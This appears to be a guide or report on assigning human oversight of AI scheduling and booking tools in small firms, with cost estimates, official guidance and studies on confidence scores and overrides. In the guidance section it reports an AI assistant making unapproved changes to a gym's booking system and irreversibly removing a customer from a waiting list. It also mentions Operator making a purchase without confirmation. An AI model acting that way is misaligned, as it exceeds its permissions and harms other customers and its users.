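Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight of high-risk systems more formally into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer checks results across many patients for signs that the system's performance is declining, and a compliance officer can order retraining after reading patients' reports. The 20 researchers based this framework on expert discussion and did not measure how many errors each layer catches. They insist that oversight never happens by accident, and that an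 organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them.

Suppose the owner of the repair company holds all six jobs and has entered 45 minutes for a boiler service that takes 70. The software books services back to back, technicians fall behind from the second visit onwards, and customers ring to complain. The owner checks the assignments and finds nothing wrong, because they all follow the 45-minute rule he set. He also handles the complaints, and may well conclude that his technicians are slow. Someone in customer service who had never seen the rule would be more likely to ask how long a boiler service takes.

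An advantage of having one person in charge is that it is clear who is responsible for an AI system. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), the Australian government's main advice to businesses on the subject, warns that complex AI systems can leave gaps where nobody takes clear responsibility. Bigger organisations often have this problem, judging by ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026). ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 specialists and found uncertainty about who is accountable when an AI system causes harm.

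### Five arrangements and what they cost

The costs here use the ICO's figure of £35 for an hour of a manager's time.

The owner can oversee everything himself. Sampling 40 jobs a week takes 40 minutes, which costs about £1,200 a year. Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents*, a magazine article on official Australian advice, says the owner can be the named person as long as someone writes it down. This is a journalist's reading of the advice and has no research behind it. The weak point, as the boiler-service example shows, is that an owner who checks whether his own rules were followed tends to find that they were.

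The owner could instead give a named member of staff the authority to stop the tool. At the repair company this would be the coordinator, who watches the board all day and will usually notice trouble first. Stopping the dispatch software means assigning about 80 jobs a day by hand, which takes four hours at three minutes each and costs about £140. That is a modest cost for a false alarm, but an employee who expects to be blamed for one will hesitate. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. The owner should therefore put in writing that the coordinator can stop either tool without asking him first, and he should not blame her for false alarms.

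Two people can also check each other's areas. The owner samples the assignments that the coordinator approved, and the coordinator reads every rule that the owner changes. If she lets 4 of the week's 12 wrong assignments through, a random sample of 40 jobs has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of them, and over four weeks the chance rises to about 80%. Sampling only works if the owner can recognise a wrong assignment, so he needs a list of who is qualified for what. The coordinator's check is harder, because she has to tell her employer that his figure of 45 minutes is wrong. Her check takes perhaps an extra ten minutes a week.

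An outside accountant, adviser or trade body doesn't have that difficulty. If an accountant charges £80 an hour and spends two hours a quarter on the records, the firm pays £640 a year. The accountant can compare the hours in the rota with those on the payslips, but won't know that a particular technician can't work on gas boilers. An outsider also arrives weeks late and sees only what the firm hands over. *SMEC AI launches national line to aid SME AI adoption* (Tarre, 2026) reports on a free, government-backed phone line for small Australian businesses. Its advice on adopting AI is useful before a firm buys a tool, but doesn't replace having someone look at the records.

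Finally, a firm can rely on the vendor, which understands the software better than anyone at the firm and whose help the subscription already covers. But the vendor doesn't know how long a boiler service takes, and it has an obvious interest in reporting that the product works. The firm also remains responsible. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, says businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), from the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that this holds even where a third party designed or supplied the agent, just as a business is responsible for what its employees do.

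No published trial seems to have compared these five arrangements in small firms, so firms have to choose among them based on cost and common sense. For the repair company, I expect mutual checking plus a few hours of the accountant's time to be worth the money.

### Separation of duties and its substitutes

Separation of duties comes from bookkeeping. If one clerk can add a supplier, approve its invoice, pay it and reconcile the bank statement, a false or mistaken payment can go through without anyone else seeing it. Accountants therefore try to have different people authorise payments, handle the money, record transactions and reconcile the accounts. In scheduling, the equivalent duties are setting a rule, accepting an assignment, keeping the record, and comparing that record with what happened.

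Full separation would take four people, and the repair company has two in its office. Small firms have always had this problem with money, and accountants have developed substitutes, which they call compensating controls:

- The owner reviews a clerk's work afterwards, for example by opening the bank statement before the clerk sees it. In scheduling, the owner would read the week's overrides.
- An outsider does the review, usually the accountant who already prepares the accounts.
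- Someone compares the firm's record with an independent one. Technicians' signed job sheets show who really went where, whatever the dispatch software recorded.
- Each person has a separate login, and the software keeps a log that nobody at the firm can edit.

All of these work after the event, so they won't help the customer who waited at home on Tuesday, but they may prevent the same problem for later customers.

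A later review is also less useful when the reviewer did the work himself. The owner gives the coordinator's assignments a second person's check when he reviews them, but rules he wrote himself still need one. According to international auditing standards, a hands-on owner can make up for limited separation of duties in a small firm, but can also more easily override whatever controls exist. So the coordinator or an outsider needs to check anything the owner does personally.

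Checking a schedule differs from checking the books because most scheduling mistakes are unintentional. An honest person who looks at a false invoice will usually spot it, but a second person will also miss a scheduling mistake unless they know something the first did not. A technician with no office experience could be a better second checker of the qualifications list than an accountant.

### What official guidance asks of small firms

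Catenacci and Cooke argue in *Right-sizing AI governance* that the whole discussion of AI governance developed around large companies that could hire specialists. They run a consultancy and stand to gain from this argument, but the guidance largely supports it.

Australia's guidance comes closest to fitting a small firm. The National AI Centre wrote the shorter "foundations" version for organisations such as small and medium-sized businesses and non-profits. It contains 30 actions, 13 for getting started and 17 for later. At the start, a firm assigns a senior leader as overall owner, writes an AI policy, gives people a way to challenge decisions, keeps a register of its AI systems, asks suppliers for proof of testing, and decides where a person can pause or override each system. Later, it makes a specific person accountable for each system and settles which supplier is responsible for what.

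That order suits a firm of 150 better than a firm of nine. In the café, one woman is both the overall owner and the person accountable for the rota builder, and she can write both down in a minute. She needs to know whom to ring at the supplier more urgently than she needs a policy, because she has no IT department to ring first. None of the 30 actions requires two people to divide a task, although the Centre suggests independent testing for uses that need extra attention.

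In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) and its foreign partners advised organisations to introduce AI agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and restrict what they can access. In August ASD drew attention to an AI assistant that had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. Dynamic Business combined this advice with the National AI Centre's and concluded that a person should approve anything hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers.

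The assistant in the incident was carrying out a user's request. A small gym's owner could therefore name someone to oversee the gym's own AI tools and still leave nobody in charge of what customers' agents can do to its bookings. Whoever sets the rules should also decide what an outside agent can change.

Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) gives New South Wales government agencies similar advice. It recommends one accountable owner for each AI agent, along with audit logs and clear escalation paths. These agencies are large and have many people who could be the owner. A micro firm can also name an owner at no cost, but its booking assistant may not keep a log the firm can read.

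The UK tried to write one self-assessment questionnaire for everybody, AI Management Essentials, but gave up. The Institute of Directors' *Business explainer* describes it as a condensed version of the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. The draft told firms to get input from people such as a chief technology officer or software engineer and an HR business manager, according to TechRepublic's *U.K. Government Introduces AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2024). The repair company has nobody in these roles. Responsible AI UK, a research network, supported the draft but wanted it to cover accountability.

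The consultation on the AI Management Essentials tool drew 65 responses. Respondents generally liked the idea but disagreed about whether the tool would overburden small firms. Some pointed out that a business renting AI from a supplier often can't answer questions about how it was trained or tested, because the business can't see that work. The government announced in DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) that it would not publish the tool, because a single version had not worked well for organisations of different sizes and roles. DSIT now plans simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms that use AI.

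The two frameworks behind the British draft are harder for such small firms to follow. In its AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to document roles and lines of communication, and to involve assessors who weren't front-line developers of the system. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and firms can pay an outside body to certify that they meet it. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and the firm to carry out internal audits with impartial auditors. A firm with one manager therefore has to pay an outside auditor or ask the coordinator to audit the manager's work.

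Singapore published its framework for AI agents in January 2026. Octonion Technologies' *The First Government Framework for AI Agents*, a software vendor's blog post, describes it as short, non-binding and the first national framework written specifically for agents. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers in advance and keep people meaningfully accountable for the agent.

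| Guidance | Intended users | Status | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Centre | Organisations new to AI, including small firms | Voluntary | Ethics principles and expert drafting |
| AI Management Essentials, UK | Any organisation | Dropped as a draft | Existing frameworks and 65 consultation responses |
| NIST framework | Any organisation | Voluntary | Expert drafting and public comment |
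| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation | Voluntary, with optional certification | Agreement among experts from national standards bodies |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations using agents | Non-binding, open to revision | Expert drafting |

None of the five seems to have published results from a trial in small firms. The British consultation came closest, but it collected opinions about a draft, and nobody measured whether firms that answered the questions made fewer mistakes.

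### How organisations assign these roles in practice

Most evidence on who holds these roles comes from surveys in which firms describe themselves. DSIT's 100 interviews come closest to fieldwork, and they showed that the person who used a tool usually checked its output, with hardly any written rules.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed people who make decisions about AI at 418 organisations that were using or introducing it. Fifth Quadrant recruited them through an online business panel in April and May 2025 and excluded organisations with fewer than 20 employees, so the repair company would just have qualified and the café would not. While 94% reported having some AI standards or guidelines, only 25% had clearly designated roles for responsible AI use and 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance.

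The survey also gives some reason for caution about such answers. Some 36% of respondents claimed to have ISO's AI management standard in place and 17% the NIST framework, although 16% of the sample were still introducing AI. Having a standard "in place" can mean anything from full certification to keeping a copy on file.

Organisations with 20 to 99 staff scored 40 out of 100 on the index, compared with 47 for those with 1,000 or more. The index covers 45 practices and gives half marks for planning to adopt one. The most relevant practice here is having a way for a person to intervene in critical AI decisions, which 39% of the smaller organisations had, compared with 37% of the whole sample. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because the smaller group had only 97 organisations and a sampling error of about ten points either way, but there is no sign that smaller organisations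 lag on this practice.

Almost 250 organisations later scored themselves with an online version of the index. According to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, 45% had an AI risk or governance committee, but only 17% had oversight measures suited to systems that learn or act on their own. These organisations chose to take part, so they probably care more about the subject than most.

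A smaller international survey produced much more positive answers. *AI Governance for Safe Rural Automation* (Lawal, Koppel and Putans, 2026) analysed 127 responses from 18 countries, gathered between November 2025 and March 2026 through professional networks and word of mouth. About 47% of the respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 250 staff. Of those who answered the question on human oversight, 87% said their organisation had implemented it. But 82% also reported using at least one high-risk AI system, a share so high that the sample is unlikely to be typical. The researchers say the answers show how organisations claim to govern AI. They did not ask who steps in when something abnormal happens.

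*Navigating the Grey Zone* (Finta, Utassy and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for governance that exists only on paper. Competition pushes small firms to adopt AI quickly, and the law requires documents and expertise they don't have, so they put visible measures in place, such as an ethics policy that nobody enforces, without meaning to deceive anyone. The paper is a literature review of 48 works, with no interviews or survey of its own. As a remedy, it proposes naming an existing senior manager as "AI Steward", keeping a register of AI tools, and having a designated employee review important outputs. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this in practice.

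The argument sounds plausible for medium-sized firms, but I doubt that it describes the smallest ones. *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses* (Vido, 2026) reports a survey by the accounting software company MYOB in which 85% of small and medium-sized firms in Australia had no formal AI policy. Vido works for MYOB, which sells software to these firms, but the figure fits DSIT's interviews. In a micro firm, someone usually seems to do some checking but nothing is written down, which is the reverse of what Finta and colleagues describe. An observer would have to spend time in such firms to find out how good that checking is.

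Their defence of the cost is also weak. They argue that a single fine would far exceed the cost of a steward and a register, but an owner will also consider how likely a fine is. If a firm has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of receiving the maximum fine of €60,000, the expected cost is €60 a year, which is less than the cost of two hours of a manager's time. Preventing a dozen technicians from being sent to the wrong place every week is a much better reason to name a checker.

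The steward's job description also cites the wrong articles of the EU AI Act for disclosure duties. It lists Articles 13 and 52, but in the final text Article 13 binds the suppliers of high-risk systems, and the rules on telling people about AI are in Article 50.

### A role sheet for the repair company

The repair company can fit its arrangements for the dispatch software and the phone assistant on one page, which the owner and coordinator both sign and date.

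| Job | Who does it | What they do | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a tool | Owner | Asks the supplier for test results; runs the tool on last week's jobs before it goes live | Coordinator tries it for a day and writes down any objection |
| Setting the rules | Owner | Sets visit lengths, travel times, qualifications and what customers' agents can change; notes the date and reason for each change | Coordinator reads every change; a senior technician checks the qualifications list each month |
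| Checking outputs | Coordinator | Approves the types of assignment that the owner has listed; records each override | Owner reviews 40 random jobs a week against the technicians' job sheets |
| Receiving complaints | Coordinator | Logs each complaint with the job number; tells staff they can go straight to the owner | Owner reads the log every Friday |
| Stopping a tool | Coordinator or owner | Switches it off without asking first, then assigns or books by hand; rings the supplier | They discuss it within a day, and nobody is blamed for a false alarm |
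| Answering for the result | Owner | Deals with refunds, staff grievances and regulators | Accountant reads the rule changes, overrides and complaints for two hours each quarter |

The sheet also needs the supplier's phone number, the steps for switching off each tool, and the name of a stand-in for each person.

If the owner spends 50 minutes a week on his reviews and the coordinator spends ten minutes on his rule changes, their time costs about £1,800 a year at the ICO's rate. The accountant adds £640. The total is about a fifth of the £12,000 it would cost to look at all 400 assignments every week. It excludes the coordinator's own approvals, which depend on how many types of job the owner puts on her list.

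The coordinator's check on the owner's rules is the one most likely to fail. She could ask a technician how long the last five boiler services took and write the times next to the owner's figure of 45 minutes, since showing her employer the numbers is easier than telling him he is wrong.

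## Choosing which outputs a person must check

The owner of the repair company decides which types of assignment the coordinator has to approve. Checking every assignment would take her ten hours a week, but if she checked none, customers would be the first to find the mistakes. The owner can make most of these decisions by asking four questions about each type of output, and a simple calculation helps with the rest.

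### Four questions

1. Does it affect someone's pay, hours or job? If it does, a person approves it before it takes effect, however often it occurs. For significant decisions about workers, the ICO's draft guidance doesn't accept checking a sample.
2. Can the firm undo it? What matters is whether someone can reverse it cheaply before anyone loses by it. The coordinator can change tomorrow's assignments until the vans leave, but she can't easily get a payment back. Outputs that are hard to undo need prior approval.
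3. Would an error show by itself? A technician at the wrong address rings the office within minutes. Nobody rings to say that the software has left a spare hour in the afternoon. Where errors show quickly, the software can act automatically and send exceptions to a person. Where they stay hidden, the firm should add sampled review.
4. How often does it occur? If there are three a week, approving each one takes less time than setting up a flag. If there are 400, the firm needs a way to pick.

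Outputs that are both frequent and hard to undo, such as the phone assistant's bookings, cause the most trouble because nobody can approve them in time. The owner could make the bookings provisional until five o'clock, so that they can be undone and the coordinator has a fixed time to check the unusual ones.

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure in a firm. It combines the legal duties with ordinary reasoning about cost. An owner will probably need to revise some answers after a month or two.

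### A shift swap, a cancelled visit, a refund and a warning

The frequencies in this table are invented.

| Output | Affects pay, hours or job? | Can the firm undo it? | Would an error show? | How often? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two technicians swap shifts | Not if the shifts match | Until the shift starts | Sometimes | 5 a week | Automatic if the shifts match, otherwise prior approval |
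| The phone assistant cancels a visit | No, for salaried technicians | Until another job fills the slot | Yes, but late | 20 a week | Automatic, with exceptions sent to the coordinator |
| A customer gets a refund | No | Rarely | Only if it is too small | 4 a week | Prior approval |
| An employee gets a warning | Yes | Not fully | Not reliably | 2 a year | Prior approval |

Most shift swaps are harmless. But a technician who exchanges an eight-hour Wednesday for a four-hour Thursday may lose half a day's pay, and a swap can leave a day with nobody qualified to work on gas. The software can compare the length, pay rate, rest time and qualifications, and allow a swap only if all of them match.

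If the assistant mishears a name and cancels the wrong visit, the customer finds out when nobody arrives. Texting the customer when the visit is cancelled reveals the error much sooner and costs a few cents. The coordinator then only needs to check cancellations where a mistake would be serious, such as a visit to a home without heating, and those made at less than a day's notice.

Customers who are refunded too little complain, but those refunded too much usually keep quiet, so the errors that cost the firm money tend to stay hidden. If there are four refunds a week, the owner can approve each one himself. If there are 100, he might let refunds under €30 go through automatically, check a sample of them afterwards, and approve only the larger ones himself.

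The warning needs approval before it is sent because it affects someone's job. The owner can't rely on the employee to point out a mistake, since the employee may be afraid to argue after being warned. Withdrawing the warning later doesn't fully repair the damage.

### How much checking is worth paying for

The 400 weekly assignments are mostly reversible, and there are far too many for the owner to decide individually. All the figures in this example are invented. The software makes 12 mistakes a week, each costing the company €60 in wasted travel and lost goodwill. The coordinator's time costs €50 an hour, and checking a job takes her 1.5 minutes. Reviewers rarely find every mistake, and she finds 70% of those in the jobs she checks.

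Suppose also that the company has a flag that picks out 80 of the 400 jobs, and that those 80 contain 8 of the 12 mistakes, leaving 4 in the other 320. A random 40 of the unflagged jobs would contain 0.5 mistakes on average, and she would find an average of 0.35 mistakes.

| What she checks | Hours | Mistakes found | Savings | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 jobs | 10 | 8.4 | €504 | €500 | €4 |
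| The 80 flagged jobs | 2 | 5.6 | €336 | €100 | €236 |
| The 80 flagged jobs and 40 random others | 3 | 5.95 | €357 | €150 | €207 |

Checking all 400 jobs finds the most mistakes but only roughly breaks even. Each check costs €1.25 and saves 70% of €60, or €42, if the job is wrong, so it pays only when the chance of a mistake is above about 3%, which is also the average across all the jobs. The chance is 10% among the flagged jobs and 1.25% among the rest, so checking pays only for the flagged ones.

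The result for checking everything is also sensitive to how many mistakes the coordinator finds. If the coordinator finds only 55% of them, checking all 400 jobs loses €104 a week, while checking just the flagged ones still gains €164.

Checking the 40 random jobs costs €29 a week more than it saves, but the owner learns what the flag misses. Without those checks, he would know that the coordinator finds five or six mistakes a week among the flagged jobs, but not whether the other 320 jobs contain 4 mistakes or 40. If they contained 40, she would find three or four in the first sample. If they contained only 4, about seven weekly samples in ten would turn up nothing, so he would need a couple of months of results before he could say much. The net gain of €207 assumes that she checks the random jobs before the vans leave. If she checks them afterwards, as in ordinary sampled review, the €21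 saving disappears and the net gain falls to €186.

### When one kind of error is very costly

Using a single figure of €60 for every mistake understates the cost of the worst ones. Suppose 100 of the weekly jobs are boilers, and the software gives one boiler job in 1,000 to a technician without a gas qualification. This mistake is dangerous, and it might also cost €5,000 in repeat work, legal trouble and lost customers. Checking all 100 boiler jobs costs €125 a week and prevents an average loss of €350. If the same mistake cost €60, the checks would prevent an average loss of about €4 a week.

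The general rule appears in a study of when language models should act and when they should ask a person, by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*. If the software is right with probability p, letting it act costs (1 − p) times the cost of an error, on average. Asking a person costs the time of the check. The firm should therefore ask a person whenever p is below this threshold:

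threshold = 1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of an error)

If a check costs €1.25 and an error costs €60, the threshold is 97.9%, assuming the person checking catches every mistake. If she catches only 70% of mistakes, a check is worth less and the threshold drops to 97.0%. For the €5,000 boiler mistake, the threshold is 99.96% at the same 70% catch rate.

A scheduling tool is unlikely to produce a confidence score that can distinguish 99.96% from 99.9%. For very serious errors, the owner should therefore ignore the score and choose which outputs to check by type of job. In this case, it would be better still to have the software block the assignment of a boiler to anyone who isn't on the gas list. This adds no weekly work, and the remaining risk is a mistake in the list, which the senior technician checks every month.

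Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look fine on average. Their examples include OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which tests AI on legal cases, finds that more cases should go to a person as the consequences of an error become more serious. It also warns that passing a case to a person doesn't guarantee a better decision.

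### Which quotes suited people at an aluminium wholesaler

A flag is useful only if it picks out the cases where a person does better than the software. The best field evidence on this from a smaller firm is about pricing. For *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) worked with an American company that buys aluminium from mills, cuts it and sells it to local industrial customers. The company had 17 salespeople at three sites, so it was probably small or medium-sized, although that number covers only the sales team.

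The company had no price list, and salespeople priced each request themselves. The researchers built a statistical model of each salesperson's pricing from 16 months of quotes. Each model estimated how much weight that person gave to things like the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the customer's history, then applied those weights the same way every time.

They then ran a randomised experiment for eight working days, covering 2,075 quotes. The salesperson first entered a price. For about 60% of quotes, an email then showed the price that the salesperson's own model would have set, which the salesperson could accept, change or ignore. For the rest, the email repeated the salesperson's price without a recommendation, so that both groups were prompted to reconsider. Average profit per item was $105.11 with the recommendation and $94.16 without it, a gain of about 11% that came from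 customers accepting more quotes.

Salespeople moved towards the recommended price on only 19% of items, compared with 14% in the comparison group, where they couldn't see it. One salesperson said they had already "considered everything there is to consider".

The experiment tested software as a second opinion on a person's work, the reverse of a coordinator checking software. To find out who should price what, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer ran simulations on 11,621 later quotes, using a separate model to predict whether each customer would accept a given price. The working-paper version of the study gives these results:

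| Who sets the price | Expected profit compared with salespeople alone |
|---|---|
| The models, for every quote | +4.9% |
| The salesperson where the two prices differ widely, the model elsewhere | +6.7% |
| Whichever a machine-learning program predicts will earn more | +7.8% |

In the most profitable arrangement, the program gave 68% of quotes to the models and 32% to people. People did better on orders with several items and on those with an unusually high or low weight or cost. Columbia Business School's *Robots vs. Humans* (2024), a summary for managers, also lists orders from new customers. That is plausible, but the regression in the working paper showed no clear effect of how recently or how often a customer had asked for a quote.

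The simulated gains depend on an accurate model of customers' behaviour, and a firm this small would struggle to copy the method. The researchers built the simulation's models from 104,336 past pricing decisions, and the repair company would need five years to make that many assignments. The simpler rule, which compares the two prices, needs less data but saves no labour, because a salesperson has to price every quote first. A small firm can still copy the idea of sending unusual cases to a person, who may have information that the software lacks.

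### Flags from fixed rules and unusual cases

A fixed rule flags any output that meets a written condition. The repair company might flag first visits to new customers, gaps of under 20 minutes between distant jobs, and work on appliances the technician has never repaired. Anyone can understand such rules and see why a job was flagged. But they only catch the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of, and a cautious owner who keeps adding rules will soon have 300 flagged jobs instead of 80.

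A flag for unusual cases compares each output with past ones. It might pick out a boiler service booked for three hours when nearly all take about 70 minutes. This can catch mistakes nobody predicted, but it also flags jobs that are unusual but correct, and misses mistakes the firm makes every week because those look normal.

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, measured how much such flags miss. They work for Docyt, a company that sells AI bookkeeping, and used six months of its records from 1,184 client businesses. Human bookkeepers had corrected 29% of the software's entries. The researchers trained a flag on past corrections, using signals such as how often bookkeepers had changed a supplier's entries and whether the amount was unusual for that supplier. They then tested it on businesses left out of the training data.

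Of the riskiest 20% of entries, 92.5% needed correction, but sending only those entries to a person would have missed 29.1% of all the corrections needed. Choosing the same number of entries by the software's own confidence would have missed 36.3%. The invented flag at the repair company also covers 20% of outputs and misses a third of the mistakes, so its miss rate seems realistic. However, mistakes were much more common in the bookkeeping data, and the researchers tested their method on old records, not in live work.

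A firm with nine staff can't train a flag like this, but its supplier might be able to, because it has data from many customers. The owner should ask whether the product flags unusual outputs and, if so, what share of known errors the flag missed in the supplier's tests.

### How well a language model's confidence predicts its errors

Some tools attach a confidence score to each output or generate one on request. An ordinary rota builder may not have a score, but a phone assistant that runs on a large language model can usually provide one. The owner might want the assistant to pass a call to the coordinator whenever the score is below 90%.

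Flagging outputs for review depends mainly on the score's discrimination, which means that correct outputs get higher scores than wrong ones. It depends less on calibration, which Rabanser and colleagues use to mean that confidence matches accuracy, so that outputs with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the scores are all 15 points too high but in the right order, the coordinator can still check the 80 outputs with the lowest scores.

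Tests from 2026 suggest that a model's stated confidence is often useful for ranking its answers but often unreliable as an estimate of their accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found that answers with higher stated confidence were generally more accurate. But on exam questions with images, all eight models tested were overconfident. The gap between average confidence and accuracy ranged from about 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to almost 60 for the worst model.

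The choice of model makes a large difference. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their confidence, with lower scores being better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105. A model that guessed at random and reported that it was guessing would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model and one of the newest, scored worst at 0.367. Newer models have since replaced the best ones, but a supplier of low-cost booking software may well use a cheap model.

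*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that overconfidence also tends to grow with difficulty. It can be severe when an agent carries out a task with many steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the tasks ended in success. An agent's confidence that it can rearrange a full day's schedule is therefore a poor reason to let it try.

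Even the ranking can fail if a model uses only a few different scores. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, asked a small model to rate 10,705 of its own answers, and it used only eight different scores. No cut-off on these scores gave a group of answers that was 90% correct. A separate score, trained on the model's internal signals, could pass 62% of answers at 95% accuracy. On new kinds of question, that share fell to 21%, even with a fresh cut-off. They tested only one small model, so better models may do well enough without a separately trained score. A cut-off that worked for one task still needs testing on the next.

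A cut-off can also stop working when the model changes. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), on labelling teaching materials, found that GPT-4o never gave a confidence above 0.9, so a cut-off at that level would have sent every case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. They gave each model information about how accurate its predictions were likely to be and recorded when it requested help. GPT-5-mini requested help in half of cases when its likely accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when its likely accuracy was about 91%. If a supplier switches models, the number of cases sent to the coordinator may triple or fall to almost none.

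Clear instructions can help an assistant decide when to ask. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as asking, and gave it more time to reason, it chose correctly between acting and asking 87% of the time, up from 65%. An owner can ask the supplier whether the assistant's instructions mention what a wrong booking costs. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by asking the model to look for faults in the work, which is also easy to try.

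None of these tests covered scheduling in a small firm, and a confidence score would miss many scheduling mistakes. For example, the software can give a very high confidence score to a shift that clashes with a day off nobody entered. A firm therefore still needs fixed rules and the random sample. Choi and colleagues point out that checking mostly low-confidence outputs gives too little weight to errors among the confident ones. They recommend random samples from every confidence band, and with 200 checks, their estimates of accuracy were much closer to the true figure when bigger bands got more of the checks.

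The owner can base the cut-off on the coordinator's time. If she has two hours a week, she can check 80 jobs, so he uses September's assignments to find the score that would have flagged about 80 a week. He then applies that cut-off to October's assignments and counts the known mistakes it would have missed. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, recommends separating the choice of a threshold from its testing in this way, and warns against relaxing the threshold after seeing the test errors. If October's result is poor, the owner should keep the fixed rules, ignore the score and try again when the supplier changes the model.

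## When a manager should change a schedule or forecast

Checking an assignment is worthwhile only if the manager then decides well whether to change it. She often knows things that nobody has entered in the software, such as that the council is closing a street on Thursday or that a technician's child is ill. But she also makes errors. Some are biases, which push her decisions in the same direction every time. For example, a café owner who remembers one terrible Saturday may overstaff every Saturday for a year. Other errors are noise, which is random variation in her decisions. Looking at the same bookings, the café owner might decide in the morning that the shift needs three waiters and in the afternoon that it needs four.

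An override helps when the manager's extra information outweighs the errors she adds. Several companies have let researchers measure this. In the best studies, the company followed some overrides and ignored others. Nearly all of these companies are large, and most of the studies cover stock and prices, with only a few on staffing.

### Two experiments with car parts

An American car-parts retailer with hundreds of stores had a tool that used local car registrations, the weather and each product's history to flag slow-selling products for removal. The company's buyers could keep a flagged product on the shelves, and did so more than half the time. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested whether the buyers were right. For 12 months and more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some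 stores and ignored them in a randomly chosen group of others. The overrides cut profitability by 5.77%.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for growth-stage products, meaning those new to the market. The losses came from mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. The researchers attribute the gain to buyers hearing from suppliers how well a new part is selling to car dealers, while the tool has no sales record to learn from. Interviews at the company confirmed that these conversations happen all the time, but the experiment didn't test whether they caused the gain.

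A later experiment, also at an American chain that sells car parts, had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan and colleagues, 2025), letting merchants adjust the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% on average, compared with running the algorithm without their adjustments. The gains were largest for products with high margins, short sales histories and large suppliers, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an editors' summary of 39 papers.

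The results may have differed because people intervened at different points. In the first experiment, the buyers had the final say on whether a product stayed. In the second, the merchants changed one number and the algorithm did the rest of the calculation. A café owner can also intervene at either point. If she raises Saturday's forecast from 120 customers to 150, the software builds a new rota that keeps everyone's breaks and days off, but if she adds a name to the finished rota, she may have to check those herself.

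The tasks were also different. Keeping or dropping a product is a yes-or-no decision, so a buyer who is slightly too optimistic can get it completely wrong, whereas a merchant who is slightly too optimistic about a forecast orders slightly too much. Buyers may also be reluctant to give up on products they chose to stock, although that is a guess.

The type of product is the best-supported explanation, because within each experiment people helped most with products that had little history for the software to use. Neither experiment compared changing a forecast with changing a final decision, so they can't show which is safer. An owner still has a practical reason to change the forecast where she can, because the software then reapplies its other rules.

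### Good and bad reasons for an override

Managers can override software far too often even when some of their overrides are valuable. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of one product category at a car-parts retailer that supplies thousands of stores. Managers overrode 48% of the software's stocking recommendations. The researchers judged that 38% of all decisions were overrides the managers probably shouldn't have made, which would mean only about one override in five was justified. In another 10% of decisions, the managers didn't step in when doing so might have improved the result.

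The study also shows how outside pressure leads to bad overrides. Some of the stores belonged to independent owners, who worried about cash and suspected the software was a ploy to sell them more stock. When managers changed a recommendation for one of these stores, they reduced the stock 37% of the time, compared with 7% for stores the company owned. This made stocking decisions worse, because the managers often left out products that would probably have sold. In a small firm, the pressure might come from a loud customer or the employee who complains most about early shifts.

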